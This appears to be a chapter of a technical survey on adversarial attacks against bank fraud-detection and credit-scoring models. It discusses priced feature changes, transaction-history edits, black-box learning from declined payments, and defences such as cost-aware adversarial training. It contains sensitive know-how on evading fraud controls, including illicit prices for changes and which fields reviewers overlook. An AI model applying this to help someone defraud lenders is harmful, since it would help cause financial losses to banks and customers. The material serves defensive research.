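A price can depend on the direction of the change and on the category chosen. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, write the prices of changing a categorical field as a matrix, with a row for each current value and a column for each new one. Their email prices run from $0.12 for a common domain to $50 for one that comes with an internet subscription. A domain that no longer accepts new users has an infinite price. Reducing the number of email addresses a bank has seen from one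 device also has an infinite price, because the attacker can't delete the bank's records, but she can add to them for $0.10.

Adding up the prices also assumes that each change must be bought separately. One false document might support several fields, and a tool that disguises a device works for the next payment too. In both cases the sum overstates what an attack costs.

The program searches for an affordable attack in a graph whose nodes are the feasible records. An edge joins two records that differ in one field, and its weight is the price of that change. The number of records grows exponentially with the number of fields, so the program builds only the parts of the graph that it visits. For numeric fields, it tries only values on a grid, and a coarse grid can miss a cheaper attack that uses values between the grid points.

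Best-first search repeatedly takes the most promising record found so far and examines its neighbours. The version in the paper keeps only one record at a time. It ranks each neighbour *t* of the current record *v* by how far the fraud score *f* falls for each dollar spent:

$$\frac{f(v) - f(t)}{c(v, t)}$$

In this invented example, the payment starts with a fraud score of 0.80, and the bank blocks anything above 0.50.

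| First change | Price | New score | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Card type | $20.00 | 0.46 | 0.017 |

The program changes the email domain first and then the device, but the two changes together aren't enough. It then changes the card and succeeds at a total cost of $20.30, although changing only the card would have worked for $20.

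Uniform-cost search examines records in order of total price, so the first successful attack it finds is the cheapest on the graph. Kireev and colleagues used it to check the greedy search, whose attacks against TabNet cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all three models, the median greedy attack cost the minimum, but the average was 1.80 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum. Such outliers are possible because a new card costs 100 times as much as a new email domain.

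Like CoEvA2, the search makes thousands of queries and uses the model's exact score from each one, so the results below apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

### Prices for a home-loan applicant

The Home Credit dataset covers about 300,000 loan applicants. Kireev and colleagues use 33 fields and treat 28 of them as changeable, which they divide into six groups.

| Group | Examples | Assumed price |
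|---|---|---|
| Application details | Hour, weekday, whether the form gives an email address | $0.10 |
| Income | Total income | $1 for each extra $1 |
| Phone | Whether the form gives a work phone | $10 |
| Circumstances that can change temporarily | Car ownership, housing, occupation | $100 |
| Lasting changes or forged documents | Education, family status, children | $1,000 |
| External credit scores | Scores from outside agencies | $10,000 a step |

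The price of a credit score is not proportional to the change. Each step moves a score *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, halfway to the maximum:

$$x' = \frac{x + 1}{2}$$

A score of 0.4 becomes 0.7 after one step and 0.85 after two, for a total of $20,000. The first $10,000 buys 0.30 and the second only 0.15. In general, with *C* as the price of a step,

$$c(x, x') = C \log_2 \frac{1 - x}{1 - x'}$$

For a rise from 0.4 to 0.85, the fraction is 0.6/0.15 = 4, so the logarithm gives two steps. The formula also prices parts of a step, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 would cost $2,630, even if nobody could buy less than a whole step.

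This is only a modelling assumption. It is loosely based on a practice in which a borrower benefits from another person's credit account, and it assumes that the agency averages the two people's scores and that the other person's score is perfect. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know how the agencies compute scores. The model mainly shows that the method can handle a price that rises as the score improves.

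The $100 group has a different problem. Three of its fields compare an applicant's registered address, current home and workplace, two at a time, and record whether they are in different cities. Exactly one mismatch is impossible, because if two of the pairs match, the third must match too. But the attack can create a single mismatch for $100. Kireev and colleagues say they avoided fields that depend on each other, and they let the attack change each field independently. If these fields mean what their names suggest, some of the successful home-loan records could not exist. Prices alone don't rule out such records, so the attack also needs the relation rules from the earlier sections.

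### What the attacks earned

Kireev and colleagues attacked a logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet. On the payment data, nearly every attack on TabNet could succeed, with an average profit of up to $125. Other combinations of model and budget yielded as little as about $10. Attacks on the logistic regression had a success rate at least 50 percentage points lower than those on TabNet, but the logistic regression classified only 62% of payments correctly, compared with 77% for TabNet and 83% for XGBoost.

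Averaged over the three models, the greedy search succeeded on 45.3% of payments with a budget of $10 and on 56.6% with $30. An attacker with $10 can't afford a $20 card and can change only the device and the email domain, for at most $0.30 in total. About four fifths of the successes at $30 therefore needed no more than $0.30 of changes.

The same table gives a 68.2% success rate for an unlimited budget, which can't be right if the published prices are correct. All three changes together cost $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can already afford them all. Searches that kept 10 or 100 records at a time had success rates of 56.0% and 56.5% with an unlimited budget, in line with the $30 result. The 68.2% may be an error or come from a different set of payments.

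No existing attack used prices of this kind, so the researchers built a baseline by adapting PGD to weight each column by its price. They could run it only on TabNet, the only neural network they tested. Even with 1,000 steps, PGD succeeded less often than the greedy search, and its successful attacks cost more.

On Home Credit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the full loan amount as the gain, so it applies to someone who never intends to repay. An applicant who exaggerates her income to get a loan and then repays it gains far less. Home Credit has also worked mainly outside the United States, so the loan amounts may be in another currency, while the prices of the changes are in dollars. If so, subtracting the prices from the loan amounts does not give a profit in either currency.

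### Equal budgets or budgets that follow the gain

A lender can always stop these attacks by removing every changeable field from the model. Any other defence is worth using only if it is at least as accurate as the resulting model.

| Model | IEEE-CIS | Home Credit |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, no defence | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Changeable fields removed | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.1% |

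On a third dataset, of automated Twitter accounts, removing the fields reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. Kireev and colleagues did not train a defence there because it could hardly have improved on removing the fields.

For the other two datasets, they tried two kinds of adversarial training on TabNet. The first gives the simulated attacker the same budget on every record. The second sets each record's budget at the attacker's gain minus a margin. With the thief's margin of $150, the second kind would train the model to resist changes costing up to $50 on a $200 payment and up to $1,850 on a $2,000 payment. It would leave a $100 payment unaltered, so the model could still use every field there.

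The graph search is too slow for training, so both defences use a version of PGD instead. This version treats category columns as continuous and assigns the lowest available price to any change of category.

Training with equal budgets worked against attackers who had no more to spend than the defence assumed, but an attacker with $1,000 could still make a large profit from a model trained to resist a $10 attacker. On the payments, training against a $30 attacker reduced accuracy so much that removing the three fields was better. This is probably because, at these prices, an attacker with $30 can change all three fields to any value, so the model can't rely on any of them.

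Training with the same attack budget for every loan hardly helped against profit-seeking attackers on Home Credit. When the model was trained with a budget of $4,000, the attacker's average profit was higher than against the undefended model. An attacker seeking a $500,000 loan can justify spending far more than $4,000, and so could buy changes the model hadn't been trained to resist. The defended model also lost useful information on small loans that weren't worth attacking.

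Part of that increase may arise because the paper averages profit over successful attacks only. Suppose three attacks earn $100, $100 and $1,000, an average of $400. If a defence stops the two small ones, the average rises to $1,000, although the total falls from $1,200 to $1,000. We would also need the total profit to know whether the defence made matters worse for the lender.

Training against attackers whose budgets depend on their potential gain worked better. On the card payments, the attacker could succeed only by accepting a smaller profit than the margin used in training. On Home Credit, training with a margin of $1 million reduced the attacks' success by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Training with margins below $500,000 did not completely stop attackers who wanted larger profits. These models also resisted attackers with fixed budgets, so Kireev and colleagues recommend this defence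 when the lender doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces.

*Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) gives a more general reason to model the attacker's gain. Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for an opponent who benefits from every mistake, which may be too cautious when the real opponent benefits from only some of them. A card thief, for example, has no interest in getting an honest payment blocked.

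The recommendation is weaker if the attacker can change the gain. When Kireev and colleagues let the attacker alter the payment amount, defended models still did better than undefended ones, but training with a stricter margin no longer reliably gave more protection.

### Boosted trees

Both defences above need gradients, so neither works directly on the boosted trees that many lenders use. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead account for the attacker's costs when growing each tree. An expert rates the cost of increasing and of decreasing each field as negligible, low, medium or high. The higher the cost, the less the field may move in that direction.

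Suppose a tree is choosing a split on claimed monthly income. Three applicants who will default claim $2,000, $3,000 and $3,300, and three who will repay claim $3,600, $4,500 and $5,000. Applicants can overstate their income by up to $800 and have no reason to understate it.

| Split | Correct with no attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| $4,200 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

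Ordinary training splits applicants at an income of $3,500, but two of the defaulters can claim enough to cross it. None of them can cross a split at $4,200, although the tree then refuses a reliable applicant who earns $3,600. For each possible split, the algorithm finds the records that could cross it and places them, one at a time, on whichever side gives the worse result. It then chooses the split with the best result when records are placed this way.

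Chen and colleagues tested the method on 25 features of links posted on Twitter, including links to spam. They used an exact solver to find the successful change with the lowest attack cost for each record, so a weak search can't explain the results. The attack cost reported below is a weighted distance, not a dollar amount.

| Boosted-tree model | Accuracy | False positives | Average attack cost |
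|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Cost ratings, strongest result | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Equal distance limit of 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Equal distance limit of 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

The main result is a rise in attack cost from 0.010 to 0.106, a factor of 10.6. An equal limit on every field can raise it further, to 0.156, but with almost three times as many false positives, so the cost ratings give a better compromise even though they don't give the highest resistance. The comparison with ordinary training is uneven because that model had 30 trees, while the others had 150 deeper ones.

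A bank may find even the better compromise expensive. If the same rates held for card payments, the defence would raise false alarms from 8,900 to 40,900 per million genuine payments. The training also limits each field separately, so it doesn't account for the total an attacker would spend on several changes.

The 2023 paper by Kireev and colleagues leaves the tree algorithm unchanged. Its method first groups numeric values into ten bins, so that every field is categorical. A neural network then learns an embedding for each category, a short list of numbers that represents it. Training the embeddings on attacked records and the rest of the network on unaltered ones pushes categories that an attacker can cheaply swap towards similar numbers.

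Similar values alone would not protect a tree, because it can still split between two free email domains with values of 0.51 and 0.52. A merging step therefore replaces both values with their average, 0.515, so switching between the two domains has no effect on any tree. A domain that costs $50 might have the value 0.90 and stay separate, so the model can still use it as a sign of an honest customer. In one test, robust accuracy was 48.3% without merging and 70.9% at the best merging setting. Merging randomly generated embeddings did not help.

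The table gives the results for LightGBM, a boosted-tree program similar to XGBoost. The second dataset contains applications for bank accounts and credit, and the third contains simulated card payments.

| Data and attacker's budget | Ordinary: no attack / attack | Robust embeddings: no attack / attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 81.2% / 53.9% | 79.3% / 78.5% | 7% |
| Bank Account Fraud, $1 | 74.1% / 49.2% | 68.1% / 67.5% | 25% |
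| Simulated card payments, $100 | 83.1% / 69.9% | 79.6% / 72.5% | 57% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of fraudsters who must alter their records before the defence improves overall accuracy. On IEEE-CIS, the defence lowers accuracy by 1.9 points when nobody attacks and raises it by 24.6 when every fraudster does, so it breaks even at 1.9/(1.9 + 24.6), or about 7%. On the simulated payments, more than half of the fraudsters would have to attack. Each dataset has equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine records. Real fraud is much rarer, so false alarms would matter more and the break-even shares could be much higher.

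A random forest with the embeddings scored 81.0% on IEEE-CIS both with and without the attack, so no affordable change helped the attacker. The published comparison doesn't include a forest trained without the changeable fields, which might have done nearly as well.

Recent tests give conflicting results on how much protection ordinary tree models need. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) attacked models that detect network intrusions. Without special training, a random forest and XGBoost caught 99.8% and 99.3% of the altered attacks, even with a large distance budget, and an exact solver confirmed that the result was not due to a weak search. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which used phishing and network data, made XGBoost's accuracy collapse with just a random search. Training XGBoost with added attacked records, equal to a quarter of the training set,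 left its accuracy at 32% with a medium budget and 7% with the largest. The same training made a random forest worse at medium budgets.

A lender should therefore test its ordinary model before paying for a defence. Neither study covers credit. Recent financial work, including FraudBench and *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, still limits attacks by the distance between the original and altered records.

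### When a price is wrong

All the prices are estimates, some taken from illicit market listings and others assumed. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their defences is that they depend on getting the prices, budgets and gains right. Prices inferred from people's behaviour, as in a field experiment in Kenya, would be more reliable.

The two papers show how large an error in pricing a change can be. In the Home Credit model, overstating income by $10,000 costs $10,000. In the 2023 paper, which uses different data, a false payslip costs about $10, whatever income it shows. Suppose an applicant who won't repay needs to overstate their income by $40,000 to get a $30,000 loan. At $1 per dollar of overstated income, the applicant would lose $10,000. At half that price, they would make $10,000, and with the payslip they would make about $29,990.

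Kireev and colleagues reply that the defender needs only a lower bound on each price. Any record the attacker can afford at the true prices is also affordable at the lower ones, so a model that resists every record affordable at the lower prices also resists the real attacker.

The argument is valid, but it has three requirements besides low prices. Against a profit-seeking attacker, the lender needs an upper bound on the gain, because a larger gain justifies more spending. The list of possible changes must be complete, as it must be for a proof that a prediction is fixed. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), which also uses uniform-cost search to compute the minimum-cost evasion, notes that adding changes to its list can lower the minimum cost but never raise it. Finally, the model must resist every record the attacker can afford, and a greedy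 search that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that it does.

Low prices also reduce accuracy. As prices approach zero, the model can rely less and less on the changeable fields, until keeping them is no better than removing them. On IEEE-CIS, removing them would lower accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%.

The effect of halving a price depends on the attacker's budget. The table below shows the effect of halving the price of changing the card type on IEEE-CIS, using the average success rates given earlier. The figures for $5 and $15 follow from the prices, because an attacker with either amount can afford the same changes as one with $10.

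| Attacker's limit | Success with a $20 card | Success with a $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| $10 | 45.3% | Between 45.3% and 56.6% |
| $15 | 45.3% | About 56.6% |
| $30 | 56.6% | About 56.6% |
| Must not lose money | 56.2% | Between 56.2% and 56.6% |

At $15, the lower price adds 11 percentage points because the attacker can now afford a card. She still can't afford one at $5, and could already afford one at $30 before the price dropped. Halving the price of the email domain would make no difference in any of the first four rows.

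The last row barely changes because most payments are worth far more than $20. A bank worried about profit-seeking thieves therefore gains little from knowing whether a card costs $10 or $20. It would learn more by checking which other fields a thief can change, since the test allowed changes to only three.

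## Editing transactions instead of features in card-fraud detection

A card thief can choose the amount, time and merchant of a purchase. A fraud model uses these along with fields that the bank's software computes from the card's history, such as the average purchase, the number of purchases in the past day and the time since the last one. These aggregated features are derived features that draw on several transactions, and they can outnumber the other features. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, describes a set of features for bank transfers in which only the amount comes directly from the transfer and 26 others come from the customer's history. An attack that edits such features directly may give them values that don't match the card's actual history.

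### How one purchase moves several features

Suppose a card has three past purchases of $40, and someone now tries to spend $400. The bank computes the average of all four purchases and the ratio of the new purchase to that average. If the new amount is *a*, then

$$\text{average} = \frac{120 + a}{4}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{4a}{120 + a}$$

| New amount | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $130 | 3.08 |
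| $200 | $80 | 2.50 |
| $100 | $55 | 1.82 |
| $40 | $40 | 1.00 |

The thief makes one choice, which determines the amount, average and ratio columns. An attack on the features alone can set each column separately. It might keep the amount at $400, raise the average to $390 and lower the ratio to 1.03. The record would pass a check of the ratio formula, because 400/390 is about 1.03. Only the card's history shows that the record is impossible, because an average of $390 requires past purchases totaling $1,160 and this card's total $120.

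Freezing the average doesn't solve the problem. If the amount falls to $200 and the average stays at $130, the ratio is 1.54, but a real $200 purchase would have a ratio of 2.50. The test would make the purchase look more ordinary than it is. Some banks may average only past purchases, in which case the average does stay fixed, at $40, and a $400 purchase has a ratio of 10. A tester therefore needs the bank's exact formula.

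Counts are harder to handle because they depend on other transactions. In a study at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, Melo and six co-authors give the example of an attack that raises a card's count of transactions over 24 hours from 5 to 12. Seven more transactions would have to fall within that period, and moving them there would change other features too.

A thief can add transactions to a card's history but can't remove the ones already there. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) tests adding transactions against neural networks that read the transaction sequence directly, and a couple of added transactions were enough to fool a network. Thieves also can't see some of the features a fraud model uses. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, give the example of the number of recent frauds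 at a shop's payment terminal, which customers and fraudsters normally can't know.

### An early test on loan applications

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) adapted three black-box attacks from image recognition to fraud detection. HopSkipJump and Boundary start from a record that the model accepts and move it towards the original. ZOO estimates a gradient from the model's scores.

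The Sony team reported its main results on the German credit data, using rejected loan applicants in place of fraudsters. Its XGBoost model correctly rejected 82 applications in the test set. The unmodified attacks succeeded on none of them, because they stopped once the risk score fell below 0.5, while the model rejected anything above 0.192. When the attacks used the model's threshold, all three succeeded on all 82 applications.

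Many of the altered values were impossible, including 87.0% of those from the HopSkipJump attack. Cartella and colleagues added a repair that rounds values that should be whole numbers, removes negative values and restores one-hot categories. They also froze four fields, including age and credit history, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

The 100% means that the attacks found an accepted application for every rejected one. The changes may have been large, because the paper describes no limit on how much the attacks could alter a record.

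To get past human reviewers, the attacks used a custom norm, a distance that counts changes to some fields more heavily than others. It multiplies the change to field *j* by

$$w_j = \alpha h_j + \beta\left[(1-h_j)(1-v_j) + h_j v_j\right]$$

Here *h* is 1 if reviewers check the field and 0 otherwise, *v* is the field's importance to the model, and *α* and *β* are weights between 0 and 1. If both weights are 0.5 and a field's importance is 0.8, a change to the field counts at 0.9 of its size when reviewers check it and at 0.1 when they don't. The attack therefore tends to change fields that matter to the model but that reviewers don't check.

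The table shows how many changes each attack made to checked fields across all the applications.

| Attack | Ordinary distance | Custom norm | Custom norm, four fields frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 (−64%) | 228 (−61%) |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 (−16%) | 418 (−25%) |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 (−16%) | 153 (−4%) |

The published falls of 64%, 16% and 16% come from the middle column, where the attacks could still change the four fields. A slide by Cartella (2021) on *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* shows them beside the counts from the last column, where ZOO's improvement almost disappears. The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of norm. With an ordinary distance, ZOO changed about two checked fields per application, fewer than either of the other attacks changed with the custom norm.

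No reviewer took part. The researchers assumed staff would check 10 of the 20 fields, so the counts measure how well the attacks avoided those 10.

### What the 13.6% counts

Cartella and colleagues had no deployed system for the German loans. They repeated the process on an undisclosed fraud-detection system in everyday use. They altered fraudulent transactions using a substitute model and submitted 44 of them to the real system.

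| Result | Transactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk score than the original | 35 of 44 | 80% |
| Accepted automatically, with no human check | 6 of 44 | 13.6% |

The 13.6% is therefore the share of these 44 altered frauds that the system accepted without review. It does not measure what share of the loan attacks carried over or what share of all frauds the system would miss. With so few transactions, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%.

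The paper doesn't report how many of the 44 the system would have accepted unaltered, so the attack may account for only part of the 13.6% success rate. It also doesn't report what happened to the other 38. If reviewers approved some of them, the attack's full success rate was higher.

Too much changed between the two experiments to attribute the fall from 100% to 13.6% to the protection that a real system provides. The loan attacks could query the target model, while the transaction attacks had only a substitute. If the altered transactions only just crossed the substitute's threshold, a small difference between the models' scores could make them fail against the production system. That system may also have used card histories or rules that the substitute lacked.

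A bank could separate these effects by scoring the same frauds four times. It would score the unaltered frauds on its full system, then score the altered versions on the substitute model, on its own model alone, and on the full system.

### Carrying an edit through the history

In Melo's version of adversarial training, the program searches the raw fields of known frauds for edits that lower the fraud score, and it updates the aggregated features after each edit.

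Some features can be updated exactly. If purchases in the past hour total $1,200, including the current $100 purchase, cutting that purchase to $50 lowers the total to $1,150. An average over *n* purchases changes by the change in the amount divided by *n*. In the earlier example, cutting the $400 purchase to $200 lowers the average by $200/4, or $50, from $130 to $80.

A change of time is harder because different transactions then fall inside each time window. An exact recalculation for every candidate would slow training too much, so the researchers use approximations:

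- **Large groups**, such as a month of payments to an online shop: a table stores the feature's average value for each hour, and the program looks up the new hour. One payment more or less hardly affects these features.
- **Small groups**, such as one card's purchases: a regression model predicts the new values from the original record and the size of the time shift. It learns from transactions that the researchers moved by between a minute and a week and recalculated exactly.
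- **Features that the regression predicts badly**: the researchers removed them from the fraud model, after checking that its performance hardly suffered.

A bank may have to give up some features to use the method. The regression could also predict a count of 2.7, or an average that doesn't match the total, so some altered records may not be exactly feasible.

The attack's budget applies to the raw edits, which avoids the question of whether changes to derived fields should count against it. Fraud experts helped set a scale on which all the largest edits together total 100 points. Changing the amount counts for up to 26 points, however many features change with it, and switching to a different card counts for 49.

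### The Feedzai results

The payment network's data contained about 34 million online card transactions, 1.2% of them fraudulent, with about 250 engineered features. The researchers trained on the first ten weeks, tuned on the next four and tested on the last six. Their undefended LightGBM model caught 58% of frauds at a false-positive rate of 1%. The main performance measure, the area under the ROC curve up to that rate, was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

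Moderate attacks lowered the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and adversarial training prevented drops of this size. Under the strongest attacks, the defended models performed much better than the undefended model, which did no better than guessing. With no attack, the defended models scored 4% to 7% lower than the undefended one. If these percentages are relative to the undefended model's no-attack score of 0.42, the defended models score about 0.39 or 0.40 with no attack, and the undefended model scores about 0.29 under a moderate attack.

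These figures give a rough estimate of when the defence is worth having. A defended model does no better under attack than without one, so if it loses 7% with no attack, it can save at most 23 of the 30 points that an undefended model loses under a moderate attack. The defence then improves the overall score only if at least 23% of frauds (7/30) carry such an attack. If the loss is 4%, the threshold is 13%. A bank that sees little sign of deliberate evasion could reasonably decide against the defence, although a stronger attack would lower both thresholds.

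The test attacks use the same approximations as the training attacks, so an error in the approximations could go unnoticed. To check for this, a bank could send a sample of the edited transactions through its real software and compare the scores. The researchers suggest a harder test, on data from a period when fraudsters are known to have changed their behaviour.

### Transfer from one model to another

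In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks made for a substitute model also fool a different one. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to attack a logistic regression for CCFD, the public card-payment dataset, and its recall on frauds fell from 0.92 to 0.56. They report that a random forest then accepted as genuine 34 of the 36 records (94%) that had fooled the logistic regression.

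The 94% figure covers only the attacks that had succeeded against the logistic regression. Before the attack, that model caught about 90 of the roughly 98 frauds in the test set. After the attack, about 38% of those 90 got past both models.

The attack also had no counterpart in real purchases. In the record the paper prints, FGSM shifted each of the 28 anonymised fields by 2.2 and lowered the amount only from 19.73 to 17.53. Nobody except the data's owner can tell what purchase, if any, would produce those 28 values.

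Two further details weaken the result. The forest caught all 96 frauds in its own test with five false alarms. That is suspiciously good, and some of the test data may have been in its training set. Fok and colleagues also report no comparison with random shifts of the same size. A shift of 2.2 in every field, in any direction, may move a fraud so far from the known frauds that the forest would classify it as legitimate.

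Attacks transferred much less often when Carminati and colleagues edited aggregated features directly, as an insider at a bank might. Their gradient attack fooled its target model 99.3% of the time but transferred only 16.1% of the time.

In the main experiments, the simulated attacker could choose only the amount and time of a transfer, and software recomputed the features. A substitute model trained on older data from the same bank screened each transfer first. The customers' transfers were real, but the researchers had to add artificial frauds because the bank had removed the real ones. The table gives the results for one scenario, with up to 20 frauds per customer.

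| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Submitted frauds that passed | Customers for whom the bank detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 93% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | 0% |

The random forest detected the attack on almost every customer, despite looking weak on single transfers, because each attack needed many transfers to pass. A bank that freezes an account after the first detection would therefore lose less than one would expect from the 63%. The second column counts only the transfers that the attacker submitted, after the substitute had held back about 40% of those planned.

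### Learning from accepted and declined payments

Substitute models require data that most thieves don't have. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates an attacker who learns only from whether each payment goes through. It divides a payment's features into those the attacker controls, those she knows but can't change, and those she can't see. A reinforcement-learning program chooses values for the features the attacker controls, gets one point if the detector accepts the payment, and adjusts its next choice. The reward is the same for a large payment as for a small one, unlike that of the profit-seeking thief Kireev and colleagues model.

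A simulator that keeps the meaning of every field gives the clearest results. The table shows the average share of payments accepted over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. The last column gives the best result from simpler attacks that imitate genuine payments.

| Detector and fields the attacker controls | 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all fields | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
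| Random forest, no card or terminal aggregates | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, all fields | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network, no card or terminal aggregates | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

Both detectors caught just over 80% of ordinary frauds, so a bank comparing them on past data would have seen almost no difference. The forest missed 18% of unaltered frauds, and only slightly more of the altered ones when the attacker could not control the aggregated features. Under the same restriction, the neural network accepted nearly all the altered frauds. The aggregated features therefore helped only the forest, perhaps because a suitable transaction amount could outweigh a suspicious history in the network's score.

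The 28% and 97% are still not estimates for a real bank. The program combines the attacker's chosen values with fixed aggregates, so a new amount doesn't change the card's average, although it would in the $400 example. Repeated attempts at one terminal don't raise its fraud count either. Lunghi and colleagues also balanced the classes, reasoning that class balance doesn't directly affect their attack, but it does affect how readily the detector flags a payment as fraudulent.

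The number of attempts also matters because, in the paper's model, a declined payment can block the card. If every declined payment blocked its card, 4,000 attempts against the forest would use up about 2,900 cards, and the first 300 attempts against the neural network would use up about 60.

### What public datasets leave out

Lunghi and colleagues used the CCFD dataset for FRAUD-RLA. Most of the dataset's fields are anonymised, so they had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled. The resulting success rates, up to 96% against the neural network, therefore don't measure what a real thief could achieve.

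The file also lacks the card histories needed to recompute an average after an edit. It covers only two days, so a tester could not rebuild a 30-day average from it even with card numbers.

Tests on a fixed dataset also give immediate and final results, whereas a bank may accept a payment and block the card later, after an investigator reviews it. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) point out that this delay makes it hard for a fraudster to learn what worked. A test that counts every accepted payment as a success ignores the delay. The bank also retrains its model as customers' habits change, so an attack may stop working before the fraudster has finished learning.

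An attacker must also get past rules outside the model. Some limit how often a card can be used within a short time, and others reject a payment regardless of its fraud score. FRAUD-RLA includes a simple rule of this kind, which rejects any payment with a value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. Most of the other tests attack only the model.

A bank can cover these gaps by replaying old payments in order on a copy of its full system. The tester edits only the raw fields of known frauds. The system then applies its rules, recomputes the features of each edited payment and every later payment on the card, and releases investigators' decisions with their original delay. For an edited fraud that nobody investigated in its new form, the tester has to assume a delay and try several values. Researchers without bank data can do the same with a simulator that keeps card and terminal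 identities, although its frauds will follow only the patterns its designers wrote into it.

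## How real applicants respond to a scoring rule: a field experiment in Kenya

The attackers in the tests so far are programs that search for the best change to each record, usually using the model's exact score. Most applicants who try to look creditworthy have no such program. They act on what they have heard about how a lender decides, and they consider whether the loan is worth the effort. To predict what they will do, a lender needs evidence about how people behave as well as about its model.

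### When a change is worth making

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues studied how applicants respond to a scoring rule in *Strategic Classification* (2016). In their model, the lender publishes the rule or somebody leaks it, and applicants change their records if approval is worth more to them than the change costs. The profit-seeking thief in Kireev and colleagues' work makes the same calculation.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 600 points, approval is worth $500 to an applicant, and each extra point costs the applicant $10. Applicants up to 50 points short then raise their scores to 600, and the lender approves people it meant to refuse. It responds by raising the threshold to 650.

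| True score | Threshold at 600 | Threshold at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | Refused | Refused |
| 560 | Spends $400 and gets the loan | Refused, since the points would cost $900 |
| 600 | Gets the loan at no cost | Spends $500 and gets the loan |
| 630 | Gets the loan at no cost | Spends $200 and gets the loan |
| 660 | Gets the loan at no cost | Gets the loan at no cost |

The lender now approves exactly the people it wanted, but some of them have to spend money to be approved. The applicant at 600 always qualified, yet she has to spend $500, all that the loan was worth to her, on points that make her no more likely to repay.

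The higher threshold works only because raising a score by one point costs every applicant the same. If some applicants pay $5 a point, one with a true score of 550 can afford the $500 for the 100 points she needs. If others pay $20 a point, one with a true score of 610 would need $800 for 40 points and gives up, so the lender approves the weaker applicant and refuses the stronger one.

A worst-case test would give a different result for the original threshold. It runs one optimiser per record and, without a cost limit, counts the applicant at 540 as a model failure if any permitted change gets her approved, even one that costs $600. Strategic classification predicts that she won't make such an expensive change. It also covers reliable applicants, whom most attack studies leave out, and the lender can use it to choose a rule that accounts for how people will respond.

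### An app that paid people for how they used their phones

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested such a rule on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics, a research organisation there, and built an app that resembled those of digital lenders. These companies score applicants on how they use their phones, and about 27% of Kenyan adults owed them money at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to a prediction of their income, intelligence or another characteristic. The researchers already knew these characteristics from an enrolment survey.

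Each week, participants accepted a "challenge" before they could see what it was. There were three kinds:

- **Control:** a flat payment, whatever they did with their phones.
- **Simple:** a payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent.
- **Complex:** up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners.

For the complex challenges, the researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule or one that anticipated manipulation, and randomly chose which participants would see the formula. Those who saw it also got a calculator with sliders that showed how much different phone use would earn them.

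One week is a short time to learn how to beat a rule, so the researchers held focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed these methods with participants when they enrolled.

### Measuring what a change costs

The control weeks showed each person's natural behaviour, and the simple challenges showed how far a payment moved it. The method assumes that the cost of a change grows with its square. A person whose natural level is *x*, and who earns *β* for each extra unit, then chooses the level *x\** that maximises

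$$\beta x^* - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(x^* - x)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x^* = x + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

If a payment of 1 cent per text leads a participant to send 25 more texts, *c* is 1/25, or 0.04. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimates for every behaviour tested. The last column below applies the formula to ten extra units in a week.

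| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Cost of ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 1.8 cents |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 1.9 cents |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | $3.02 |

Calls were harder to change than texts, and incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones because someone else has to make them. People at the 90th percentile of ability found a change about twice as easy as those at the 10th, so the threshold example is realistic in making changes harder for some people than for others.

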